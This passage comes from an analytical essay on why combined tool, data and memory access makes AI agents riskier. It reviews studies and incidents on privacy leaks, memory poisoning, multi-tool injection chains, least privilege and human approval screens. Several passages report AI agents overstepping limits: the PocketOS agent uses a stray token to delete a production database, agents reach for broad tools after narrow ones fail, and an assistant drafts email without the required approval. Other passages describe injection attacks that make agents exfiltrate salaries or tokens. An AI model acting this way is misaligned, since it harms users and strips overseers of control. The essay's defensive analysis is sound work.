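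The agents were much better at protecting data that looks sensitive. They leaked credit-card details at an average rate of 17.1% and personal preferences at 84.7%. A filter that searches outgoing messages for card numbers would therefore cover the type of data that agents already protect best.

Sharing less is only a partial answer, because it can also withhold information a task needs. *CIMemories* tests models with about 147 stored facts on each of ten invented people, and measures both how much they wrongly reveal and how much of the needed information they share. GPT-4o revealed 14.8% of the facts at least once where it shouldn't have, but shared only 43.9% of what its tasks needed. Qwen-3 32B shared 57.6% and wrongly revealed 69.1%. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 more cautious instructions, its messages contained fewer violations but also less useful information. *CI-Work*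 (2026) found the same tension in workplace tasks, where models that conveyed more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40.

Training may do better. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small model's violations on *CIMemories* below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model.

The test is limited because people disagree about norms. *AgentCIScope* and *CIMemories* both deal with this by having a language model judge each disclosure from three attitudes to privacy, from strict to relaxed, and keeping only the cases where all three judgments agree. This makes the results a more convincing measure of clear mistakes, but a firm still has to decide contested cases itself, such as whether a team leader may know the team's total pay.

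### How memory joins sessions

An agent with persistent memory can combine pieces of information that arrive weeks apart. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the code used to book it. Later, the user comes across a directory entry explaining that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The agent now has enough information to reveal where the user is going, when and why, perhaps while writing a packing list.

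A check when each note is saved wouldn't reliably catch this, because each note is harmless on its own and the later ones don't exist yet. Borrowing the American rule on compilations runs into the same problem, because the new association appears only when the last piece arrives, and nobody may be checking by then.

Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems on 288 invented cases of this kind. In each, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered an ordinary request using notes from earlier sessions. It was told not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers gave the complete sensitive fact. Disclosures occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when the model received the full transcripts and none when it received no history.

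The memory systems leaked less than complete transcripts would have, partly because they lost or failed to retrieve some of the pieces. Their leak rates are also far below the 88.6% for combined tool outputs, but the two tests differ too much to show that memory is safer. In the tool tasks, the agent needed every revealing record to do its work.

The researchers then tried five defences. The results for one of the memory systems, A-Mem, were:

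| Defence | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Mask personal details in the notes | 0% | 5.2% |
| Replace names and codes that link notes | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Retrieve only one note | 0% | 13.2% |
| Have another model filter the answer | 0% | 27.8% |

Masking details and retrieving a single note stop the disclosures by removing information that the tasks also needed. Filtering looks best partly because the scoring raised its completion rate. Some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details, which the filter removed. Filtering brought no similar gain on tasks judged by their content.

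In 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, replacing the names that linked the notes still reduced disclosure from 16.4% to 7.7%. This is the most informative result on combined access because it shows that the links between the notes mattered as well as the facts in them. A firm that checks only which facts its assistant has stored will therefore miss part of the risk.

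Violations also accumulate with use. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the stored facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, it revealed 25.1%. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact in any one message, and messages are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5% chance per message becomes 23% over five messages and 87% over 40, so an assistant can pass a short trial and still leak regularly over a year.

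### Data from Monday, instructions from last month

Attackers can also exploit the link that memory creates between sessions. Suppose the firm forbids any session from combining private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel, but doesn't count memory. On Monday the assistant can use the payroll folder and its memory. The manager asks what the director earns, and the assistant saves the figure. On Friday the assistant can open web pages and use its memory. A page tells it to put any salaries it knows into a web address and open that address. It does, and the salary leaks. Neither session breaks the rule, because Monday's counts as having only private data and Friday's as having only untrusted input and an outbound channel.

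An instruction can travel in the same way. Suppose the assistant reads on a web page that the manager likes all pay correspondence copied to a certain address, and saves this as a preference. Three weeks later, the manager asks it to send the monthly total to the accountant. In this session the assistant can use payroll data and memory and send messages, but it can't read web pages or incoming email. It reads the saved preference and copies the message to the outsider's address. Planting text in an agent's memory to influence later sessions is called memory poisoning.

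For the attack to succeed, the agent has to save the text, retrieve it in a relevant session and then follow it. Any of these steps may fail, but the attacker doesn't need to be present for the later ones, and by then the text looks like the assistant's own note about its user. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe how text from a repository, a web page or a tool can become lasting "control state" that shapes what an agent does. They cite studies in which malicious memory entries persistently influenced agents, and others in which even harmless experience made agents less safe in high-risk settings. Their main concern is whether a grant should survive such a change in memory.

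An assistant can therefore stay within a per-session limit every day and still have the combined access over a month. To find such combinations, the firm should compute the closure of all the grants used in any session that shares the memory. This slightly overstates the risk, because a session can read only notes saved earlier. A salary saved on Friday can't leak through a session held the previous Monday. But an assistant used daily repeats the same kinds of session, so their order soon stops mattering.

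### A fifth unsafe pair

The office assistant's memory already counts as private data. It also needs the untrusted label, because some of its notes come from emails and web pages that outsiders wrote. Adding this to the model takes only one more rule, which is that memory yields untrusted input.

Memory with sending email (3+5) now has all three properties, which makes it the fifth unsafe pair. A planted note can supply the instruction, the other notes supply the data, and email can send the data out. Payroll with memory and sending email (1+3+5) also becomes unsafe because it contains that pair, so the number of unsafe combinations rises from 18 to 20 of the 26.

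The increase of two removes one of the firm's better options. Under the old labels, the firm could remove access to web pages and incoming email and keep an assistant that read payroll, remembered things and sent messages. Under the new labels, the only safe combination of three grants is payroll, incoming email and memory, which leaves the assistant unable to send anything. If the assistant has to send email, the firm can add only one other grant, either payroll or web pages.

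The new label assumes that text from outsiders could have entered the memory. An assistant that had only ever had payroll, memory and sending access would hold no such text, unless the manager pasted some in or another agent shared its notes. A firm that removes an existing assistant's access to web pages and incoming email should also clear its memory, because notes from those sources would otherwise remain.

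### Separating, expiring and labelling memories

Clearing all memory often makes it pointless, so the firm may prefer a more selective approach, such as separating memories by subject. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted a user's stored facts under headings such as health, finance and employment before giving them to seven models. With a flat list, facts from one part of life wrongly affected answers about another in 56.2% of tests on average. Sorting the facts and letting the model add headings reduced this by 8.8 percentage points. The rate at which models failed to use a relevant memory also fell, from 23.3% to 20.7%.

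That is a modest benefit, and headings offer little protection against an attacker because the model still receives every note. Leakage fell much further, to 24.4%, when Hannoon and colleagues supplied only notes sufficiently similar to the request, but models then failed to use a relevant memory in 71.3% of tests.

For security, the firm would need to keep payroll notes in a separate store that the assistant can't open in any session where it can read web pages or send email. This would make it harder to do tasks that need both payroll notes and email or the web. For example, the assistant couldn't recall last month's pay query while replying to the accountant about it, so the manager would have to supply the figure again.

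Expiry deletes notes after a set time, which limits how long a planted instruction can remain in memory and how many harmless facts can accumulate. An experiment in *CIMemories* suggests that expiry could also reduce accidental leaks. Mireshghallah and colleagues held constant the number of facts GPT-5 needed and added facts it should withhold. Violations rose steadily, while the share of necessary facts that its messages included stayed about the same. Removing the extra facts should therefore reduce leaks without making the messages worse.

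It is hard to know what is surplus, since a fact the agent should withhold in one task may be essential in another. A 30-day limit would delete the manager's lasting preferences along with the planted ones, and it would not stop the salary saved on Monday from being sent on Friday. The firm could keep preferences for longer if the manager confirmed them, but that would add another approval to click through.

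Source labels attach to each note a record of where its content came from. A session then takes on the labels of the notes it actually reads, so the firm no longer has to assume the worst about the whole memory. The count for the office assistant depends on what the notes contain:

| What the memory contains | Unsafe combinations of 26 |
|---|---|
| Neither private data nor outsiders' text | 16 |
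| Outsiders' text only | 17 |
| Private data only | 18 |
| Both | 20 |

If the assistant opened only non-confidential notes that the manager had typed, memory would add no unsafe pair, and payroll, memory and sending would be safe together again.

The software around the model has to attach the labels, because a model fooled by a web page may label the page's text as the manager's. When the assistant summarises a week's work, the summary draws on payroll, emails and web pages, so it has to carry all their labels. Such summaries are probably the most useful notes an assistant keeps. If the firm blocks them from any session that can send email, the assistant can't use much of what it learned in those sessions. If the firm allows them, the count goes back to 20.

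## Deciding whether the combination is a risk of its own

The closure shows what the office assistant could do with its grants, but it doesn't measure harm, so a leak of one lunch order counts the same as a leak of every salary. Some sets of grants add no harm in combination beyond what the separate reviews already cover, so the firm needs to know how much this combination adds before introducing a control for it.

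### The excess-harm test

Combined access is a distinct risk when the expected harm of the grants together exceeds the sum of their separate harms. Let H(A) be the harm a firm expects in a month from an agent with the grants A = {g₁, …, gₙ}. Then

excess harm = H(A) − [H({g₁}) + … + H({gₙ})],

and the combination is a risk of its own when this is above zero.

This calculation for payroll and web access uses invented figures. An agent that can read 2,000 payroll records but can't send anything discloses none of them to outsiders. An agent that can only fetch web pages also discloses none, because it has no records. Suppose an agent with both has a 1% chance each month of meeting a page that deceives it into sending out all the records. The expected disclosure is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 records a month. The separate harms sum to zero, so all 20 are excess harm from the combination.

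The subtraction matters when a grant does harm by itself. If the assistant also showed one record a month to the wrong colleague, which needs no web access, the separate harms would sum to 1, the joint harm would be 21 and the excess would still be 20. For grants that don't interact, such as payroll access and an offline currency converter, the excess is zero. The excess can also be negative. An agent that can pay suppliers but can't open their invoices might make five wrong payments a month, but only two once it can check the invoices.

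The harm behind an average of 20 records is uneven, because everything leaks in one month out of 100 and nothing leaks in the others. The chance of at least one complete leak in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. A firm that could survive many small leaks but not one complete leak should measure harm in money or lost business instead of records.

The 1% is the weakest part of the calculation. It combines the chance of meeting an attack with the chance that the attack works. The disguised email that OpenAI tested worked half the time, so a 2% monthly chance of meeting an equally effective attack would give 1%, but a firm would have little evidence for the 2%. Any chance above zero produces an excess, so the firm needs the figure only to judge whether the excess is worth acting on. At a monthly chance of 0.01%, the expected loss is 0.2 records, which is still a distinct risk but one that many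 firms would accept.

### How many flaws need several tools

The most direct evidence that combining tools creates risks of its own in real software comes from *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026). They tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, with 998 tools in total, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them, of which 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. In their motivating example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step suits the request, but together they let a stranger's text run as a program on the user's computer.

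The 83% is probably too high as an estimate of how many agent flaws depend on combinations, because the search was designed to find them. ChainFuzzer works backwards from danger:

1. It scans each tool's code for a risky operation that the tool's input can influence, such as running a command, querying a database or requesting a web address. It found 199 such tools.
2. It looks for other tools whose output could reach the risky ones, directly or through a saved file or database record. This produced 2,388 candidate chains.
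3. For each chain, a language model writes a request and keeps revising it until the agent follows the whole chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains.
4. It inserts harmful text, rewording it if the agent's model refuses, and checks whether the risky operation ran with that text.

This procedure counts routes to risky tools. There are 302 multi-tool findings and only 199 risky tools, so some tools must appear in several findings. For example, a tool that runs commands might receive text from a web page, a download and a database. That would count as three multi-tool flaws, although one repair to the tool could fix all three. Wu and colleagues recommend some repairs of this kind, such as replacing a tool that runs any command with one that fills in a fixed template. A careful reviewer looking at that tool alone might have asked for the same change.

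The choice of applications also raises the share of flaws that need composition, since Wu and colleagues included only applications that support work with several tools. When they switched off the search for chains, the number of flaws found fell from 365 to 63, exactly the number of single-tool flaws. A search without chains could hardly have found anything but single-tool flaws, so the drop adds little support to their view that most flaws need composition.

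Many of the flaws also have little relevance to an office assistant. In 225 of the 365 cases, the harmful text came from a malicious user, but the firm trusts the manager who uses its assistant. In the other 140, it came from outside content such as a web page. Those are the relevant cases, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many of them needed several tools. The program also looked for only five types of attack, such as hostile commands and database queries, and passing payroll data to a stranger isn't one of the five.

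Wu and colleagues reproduced 302 attacks that pass through several tools in widely used applications, which means dangerous combinations exist in practice. It is not known how many of them a typical firm's agent has. Li, He and colleagues (2025) add in *STAC* that tool calls that look harmless individually can do harm together, and that this harm is apparent only from the whole sequence.

### Valid permissions and harmful results

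Two cases in AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, an entry in an online reference on AI agents, show how this happens outside a fuzzing experiment. The first is a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis, which used invented data on the database service Supabase. An outsider filed a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. When a developer asked a coding agent to look through the tickets, the agent followed the instructions by reading secret tokens from another part of the database and writing them into the ticket, where the outsider could see them. AgentWiki quotes the verdict that "no database permissions were violated". The agent had permission to read the tickets, read the tokens and write replies, so an access log would have shown three permitted operations.

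The second case was a real attack on Cline, an AI coding tool. Cline used an AI bot to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on its public project page. In 2026 an attacker put an instruction in the title of a report, and the bot followed it. The attacker then stole the credentials for publishing Cline's software and released a malicious version. The bot was allowed to read reports and run commands, so the attack began with valid permissions, but its later stages relied on stolen credentials. The Supabase demonstration is therefore a purer example of an attack through valid permissions, although it had no victims.

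A combination can cause harm without an attacker. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a car rental software company, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete company data in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of people who were arriving to collect cars. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains why one request did so much damage. The token was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions on Railway, the company's cloud platform. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data.

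Accounts of the recovery differ. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes a partial backup with significant gaps. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company had its data back two days later.

By the excess-harm test, PocketOS had a combined risk. Neither reading the company's code nor sending requests to Railway without a token could delete the database, but an agent with both abilities was able to delete it. There was no hidden instruction and no private data left the company, so a reviewer who looked only for private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel together could have missed the danger.

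It is hard to say how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but that count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many agents were in use. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a product for guarding agents.

### The case for a distinct risk

These cases support three arguments for treating combined access separately. One is that the harm from combined access can exceed the sum of the harms from each grant. Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and the payroll figures show how large the difference can be. A firm that adds up its separate risk assessments would expect the agent to lose no records, when it should expect it to lose 20 a month.

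Another argument is that someone who reviews one item can't see the added risk of the combination. The payroll reviewer is right that it is harmless for the manager to read salaries, and the web reviewer is right that the pages are public. Better training wouldn't change either answer, because each reviewer was asked about only one item. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* gives an example in which no data leaves the organisation. A database tool handles confidential records under strict access rules, and a planning tool handles ordinary internal material under looser ones. Both are configured correctly, but if an agent passes a query result from the database tool to the planning tool, confidential records are now in a tool without the protection they require.

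The third argument is that an outsider has to deceive fewer parties when one model has all the access. Organisations often divide sensitive work among people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a payroll clerk has the 2,000 records but no web access, while a researcher has web access but no records. An outsider who wants the records has to deceive the researcher into asking for them and the clerk into handing them over. If each has an independent 1% chance of being fooled in a given month, the probability that both are fooled is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the expected loss is 0.2 records a month. If one model fills both roles and has the same 1% chance of being fooled, a single deception is enough, and the expected loss is 20 records a month.

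Separation of privilege is an old idea in security and one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. Under this principle, a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. An agent with tool, data and memory access lacks this separation because it holds all the permissions itself.

The hundredfold difference overstates the protection from dividing work between two people, since the two chances are rarely independent. The clerk is more likely to comply when a convincing request comes from the researcher, who is a colleague. Many firms also don't divide the work at all. But combined access is still riskier than divided work whenever deceiving a second person takes any extra effort.

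### Is it only excess privilege?

A sceptic can reply that every case so far is a failure of least privilege. The Supabase agent didn't need access to secret tokens to look through support tickets, and the PocketOS token should have been limited to the function it was created for. Narrower permissions would have prevented both incidents, without any need to treat the combination as a separate risk.

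That is correct about both incidents. Two studies from 2026 make it possible to test how far the objection goes.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose tools with more privilege than they need. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios had a task and six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Any of the six could complete the task. For instance, an agent asked about a meeting might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files. The narrow tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns, and the researchers recorded whether it used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

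Six of the 11 models chose a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models were much more likely to choose a broad tool after a narrow one failed. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The agent at PocketOS behaved similarly when it hit a credential problem and turned to a more powerful token.

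Telling the models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less once tools began to fail. General safety training cut one model's score on a test of harmful requests from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at reducing the use of broad tools worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

These results partly support the sceptic. A firm that leaves a broad tool available should expect some agents to use it, so it should remove the tool. In this study, agents would lose nothing they needed, because the researchers made sure that the narrow tools were always sufficient. For the same reason, the study can't show what happens when a job needs every grant. Yang and colleagues leave workflows that need several tools to future work.

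*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) applies least privilege at each step of a task. Its program records what each tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. The program works out which tool the task needs next and shows the agent only that one. It hides a risky tool until a trusted step has recorded the authorisation. For example, an agent asked to reply to a colleague can't see the email-sending tool until the recipient has been confirmed. Software outside the model enforces this, so an agent that reads a hidden instruction to send an email before then has no tool to do it with.

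The test of the program used a library of 100 tools and 80 tasks, each with three versions of an injected instruction. A simple simulated agent, which obeyed every injected instruction it could, made the harmful call in all trials when it could see every tool. Showing it only the tools the task needed reduced this to 25% of trials, and requiring authorisation as well reduced it to zero. Seven commercial and open models also made the harmful call in 25% of trials when shown only the needed tools, and in none when authorisation was also required. They still completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool.

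The results are uniform because they follow from how the tasks were designed. In a quarter of the tasks, the shortest route to the goal used a risky tool that the agent wasn't yet authorised to use, and every model called that tool when it was visible. The protection also failed when injected text could forge the authorisation. This is still the better evidence for the sceptic's view, because within the attacks tested, well-timed least privilege removed the whole problem without any rule about combinations.

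The method has two gaps that matter for the office assistant. One is that its risk labels describe each tool separately. Tools that only read, such as search, get the low label and need no authorisation. A tool that fetches web pages would probably get the low label too, even though it is the tool that can leak a salary by including it in a web address. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that a tool can be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with others, and that their labels don't capture this.

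The program also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after authorisation. Suppose the accountant emails to ask for the month's payroll total, and the manager tells the assistant to answer. The assistant has to read the email, open the payroll folder and send a reply. It needs all three permissions, so none can be removed, and the manager has approved the recipient. But if an outsider has taken over the accountant's account and hidden an instruction in the message, the assistant may send the full salary list instead of the total.

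Least privilege still reduces the excess. In the illustrative case of 20 records lost a month, if the firm limits the overlap between payroll and web access to one session in ten, the expected loss falls to 2. This assumes that deception is equally likely in every session and that no memory links them. The firm should do this first, since it takes little effort and needs no new theory. The remaining loss of 2 records isn't due to excess privilege, because it comes from work that would stop if either grant were removed.

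### Does the label separate anything?

Another objection is that nearly every useful agent combines private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel, so a firm learns almost nothing from knowing that an agent has the combination. The evidence usually cited is a survey in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), which found the combination in 98 of 100 commercial and public agents. SecurityWeek makes the stronger claim that all three parts are necessary for an agent to achieve its goal.

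The figure needs some care because Adversa AI, the security company behind the survey, has a commercial interest in agents looking dangerous. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) calls the survey independent, but all three lead authors list an affiliation with Adversa AI. The company announced the results on its own site as *The AI risk quadrant for agents*. Outside contributors came from Cisco, CrowdStrike and the US standards agency NIST, among others. Adversa AI has published its scoring rules, so readers can check how it reached the figure.

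Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* counts an agent as having the combination if it takes in content that someone other than its operator wrote, can read private or privileged data, and has any default channel for sending data outside. This definition is broad but close to the one used for the office assistant. The scores describe each agent's documented default settings, and the researchers didn't attack the agents, so the survey doesn't establish that any of the 98 with the combination would leak data. They picked the 100 agents for market relevance and to cover ten classes of agent, so 98% isn't an estimate for all agents in use.

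The report is inconsistent about the exceptions. It attributes the lower risk of some conversational and read-only analytics agents to a missing part of the combination. But it counts only two exceptions, one among general assistants and one among data engineering agents, and none among conversational agents. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower than 98%, or the report's explanation for the lower risk may be wrong. Either way, the combination is common enough for the objection to stand.

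It does count against a yes-or-no label for products, however. A firm approves a particular agent with particular grants, and the firm can withhold some of them. Even with memory labelled as both private and untrusted, six of the office assistant's 26 combinations are safe, although the product it runs on would almost certainly be among the 98.

Agents with the same label can also have very different excess harm. If one agent has 2,000 payroll records and another has three meeting agendas, and both have web access and a 1% monthly chance of deception, the expected monthly loss is 20 records for the first and 0.03 agendas for the second. The survey's other scores vary widely too. Neelou and colleagues rated 11 of the agents as capable and well defended, and 40 as capable with weak defences. If almost every agent has the combination, it is more useful to assess what data an agent can reach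 and what limits it, and the excess-harm test covers both.

### When the model is at fault

Some people would blame the model. A model that never obeyed hidden instructions couldn't be turned against its user, and one with better judgement wouldn't have deleted PocketOS's database. On this view, the combination is harmless and the developer should fix the model.

The arithmetic partly supports this view. Expected harm in the payroll example is the chance of deception times the number of records, so if the chance were zero, the excess would be zero too. A model that is a tenth as likely to be deceived reduces the expected loss from 20 records a month to 2. But if the firm then gives that model access to ten times as many records, the expected loss returns to 20. Better models tend to get more access, which can cancel the benefit of their being harder to deceive.

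Zero is also hard to reach or verify. Wu and colleagues measured how well a model's own refusals protected the tools behind it by repeatedly testing 100 of the flaws they had confirmed on agents running GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. Plainly harmful text triggered the flaw in 18.2% of 500 trials. When the program split the text into innocent-looking pieces, encoded it or changed its format, the rate rose to 88.6%. The second figure is high partly because the sample contained only flaws that the program had already managed to exploit. Still, a firm that had tested the model only with the plain text would have greatly underestimated its risk.

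Neelou and colleagues report that attacks in which a hidden instruction leads an agent to do damage are "still mostly lab-demonstrated", and that most confirmed incidents came through infected software packages, connectors and marketplaces. The monthly chance that an ordinary firm's agent is deceived may therefore be well below 1% today. They warn against being reassured by this, because they expect the gap between laboratory and real attacks to close once an attack can spread itself from agent to agent.

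The PocketOS deletion shows how relying on an agent's judgement can fail. Geo News reports that the agent ignored a rule against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A token limited to its intended use would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the model decided.

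So the combination can be a risk even when the model is also at fault. The firm can't retrain a model that it rents from another company, but it can change the agent's access grants the same day.

### Employees with the same access

The strongest objection to treating the combination as a separate risk is that a firm's staff already have it. A payroll manager reads salaries, opens email from strangers, browses the web and can write to anyone. Staff fall for fraudulent emails too. If the firm has never put a special control on the manager, it is odd to insist on one for the manager's AI assistant.

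Neelou and colleagues largely accept the comparison. They describe an agent as a new case of an old problem, the powerful insider who can make mistakes, and recommend the usual remedies of least privilege, monitoring and an extra check on irreversible actions. Some of these remedies restrict combinations of access. In many finance departments, for example, the person who adds a supplier can't also approve payments to it, even though both tasks are routine. Firms therefore treat combined access as a risk among employees, but usually only where the possible loss is large. They should treat an agent with the same pair of permissions the same way.

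The assistant also differs from the manager in practical ways. Instructions that deceive one copy of an agent will probably deceive other copies, so an outsider can reuse them at every firm with the same product. The same trick is less likely to work on every manager, because people differ. An agent can also finish before anyone notices, as happened in nine seconds at PocketOS. And when an assistant works through its user's account, its actions appear in the logs as the user's. Neelou and colleagues point out that an investigator then can't tell what the manager did from what an outsider made the assistant do.

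This doesn't prove that an assistant is easier to deceive than a person, and some models may be harder to deceive than some people. The firm can use the payroll manager as a benchmark. Suppose the manager has a 0.1% monthly chance of being tricked into sending out the payroll file, an expected loss of 2 records a month. At a 1% chance, the assistant adds 20, for a total of 22, or eleven times the risk the firm has accepted so far. If testing brought the assistant's chance down to 0.1%, it would add only 2, about as much as a second payroll manager. The firm has little reason to require a special control for the assistant if it would hire a second manager without one.

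## Approving permissions and actions one at a time

If the firm decides to act on the assistant's excess harm, the simplest gate is to have a person approve each request, which its software already supports. This works well when the danger is visible in the request, but badly when the danger comes from something the agent did several steps earlier, or when people have approved so many safe requests that they no longer read them. These two failures need different fixes, even though in both cases the only thing recorded is that a person clicked "allow".

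### Approval at two moments

A reviewer can step in when an agent is granted permissions and again when it is about to use them. When permissions are granted, the reviewer sees an account and a list of permissions but knows little about the tasks to come. By the time the agent proposes an action, the reviewer knows the task and can see the details, such as an email's recipient and text. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval before acting as of April 2026.

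For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, choosing "Always allow" for a permission removes the later check, so one click during setup can approve many future actions.

The settings didn't always do what their names suggested. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before using Gmail, but its agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser without asking. A firm that carefully reviewed the Gmail permission could still have missed that the browser gave access to the same mailbox. These products change often, so a firm should repeat such tests on its own assistant.

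### What separate approval does well

Approving an action just before it runs lets the reviewer use facts that nobody wrote down in advance. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all the temporary files in a project folder, which may or may not be safe depending on how the user works. They argue that even a perfect model couldn't settle such cases, because the request doesn't contain the necessary information. In the office assistant's case, emailing the month's payroll total is right on the day the accountant asks for it but odd on most other days, and the manager knows whether the accountant has asked.

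People seem to judge permission requests by what the access allows and whether it fits the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 67.3% were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

Separate approval also keeps a person responsible for each decision. If the assistant sends a wrong payment instruction, the firm can find out who approved it. An approval record helps an investigator distinguish the manager's actions from the assistant's.

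Approving actions one at a time also blocks little legitimate work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The day had 18 actions, 11 necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 that went beyond them. The 34 participants who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and blocked 59.6% of the others. They spent about 142 seconds in total, or 8 seconds per action.

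Participants who reviewed actions one at a time largely matched their decisions to the stakes. They approved 88% of unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% of attempts to read private messages and 21% of public posts announcing that the user was travelling. Participants who set standing rules beforehand blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. The reviewers did respectably for such quick decisions, but the conditions favoured them because they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal.

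### Local and cumulative violations

In Yan's study, the description of each action gave participants what they needed to judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied cases where the description isn't enough. They call a violation local if a reviewer can recognise it from the proposed action and its details, as with a transfer to a prohibited recipient. They call it cumulative if the reviewer can recognise it only by relating the action to earlier steps.

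In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile a set of supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in one supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved both the email tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. But sending it would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user had ruled out.

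The user could open the file, but the request gives them no reason to. The payroll manager could likewise approve an attachment containing every salary instead of one total.

Separate approval can catch some of the harm that comes from combined access, provided that the prompt shows the evidence and somebody reads it. For example, an assistant needs access to both payroll and email to send salaries to a stranger. If the prompt shows the stranger's address and the salaries in the text of the message, the violation is local even though it required both grants, and an attentive manager will stop it. If the salaries are instead in an attachment sent to a familiar address, the violation is cumulative.

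### Four ways to present the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the evidence in the prompt matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each participant decided on 12 requests, half of them violations, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time |
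|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last screen shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the proposed email would send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't flag this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare this information with the instruction to send totals only.

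Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by a further 8.3 points with the last screen, which organised the same facts. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, organising the facts reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. The last screen may therefore be no better than a plain log at preventing unsafe approvals. There is slightly stronger evidence that it saves time, about five seconds per decision.

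Even with the best screen, participants approved 7 of 40 local violations and 22 of 80 cumulative ones. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30, the same as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to describe data that passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

The extra caution also makes people refuse more legitimate requests, and the rarer violations are, the more legitimate requests they refuse for each additional unsafe one they stop. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the shortest screen with the best one would lead them to stop about 3 more unsafe requests and refuse about 58 more legitimate ones over 1,000 requests. That may still be worthwhile, since the manager can reconsider a refused email but can't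 recall a leaked payroll file. But people probably wouldn't behave as they did in the study, because they would see 99 safe requests for each unsafe one.

### Letting software check the history

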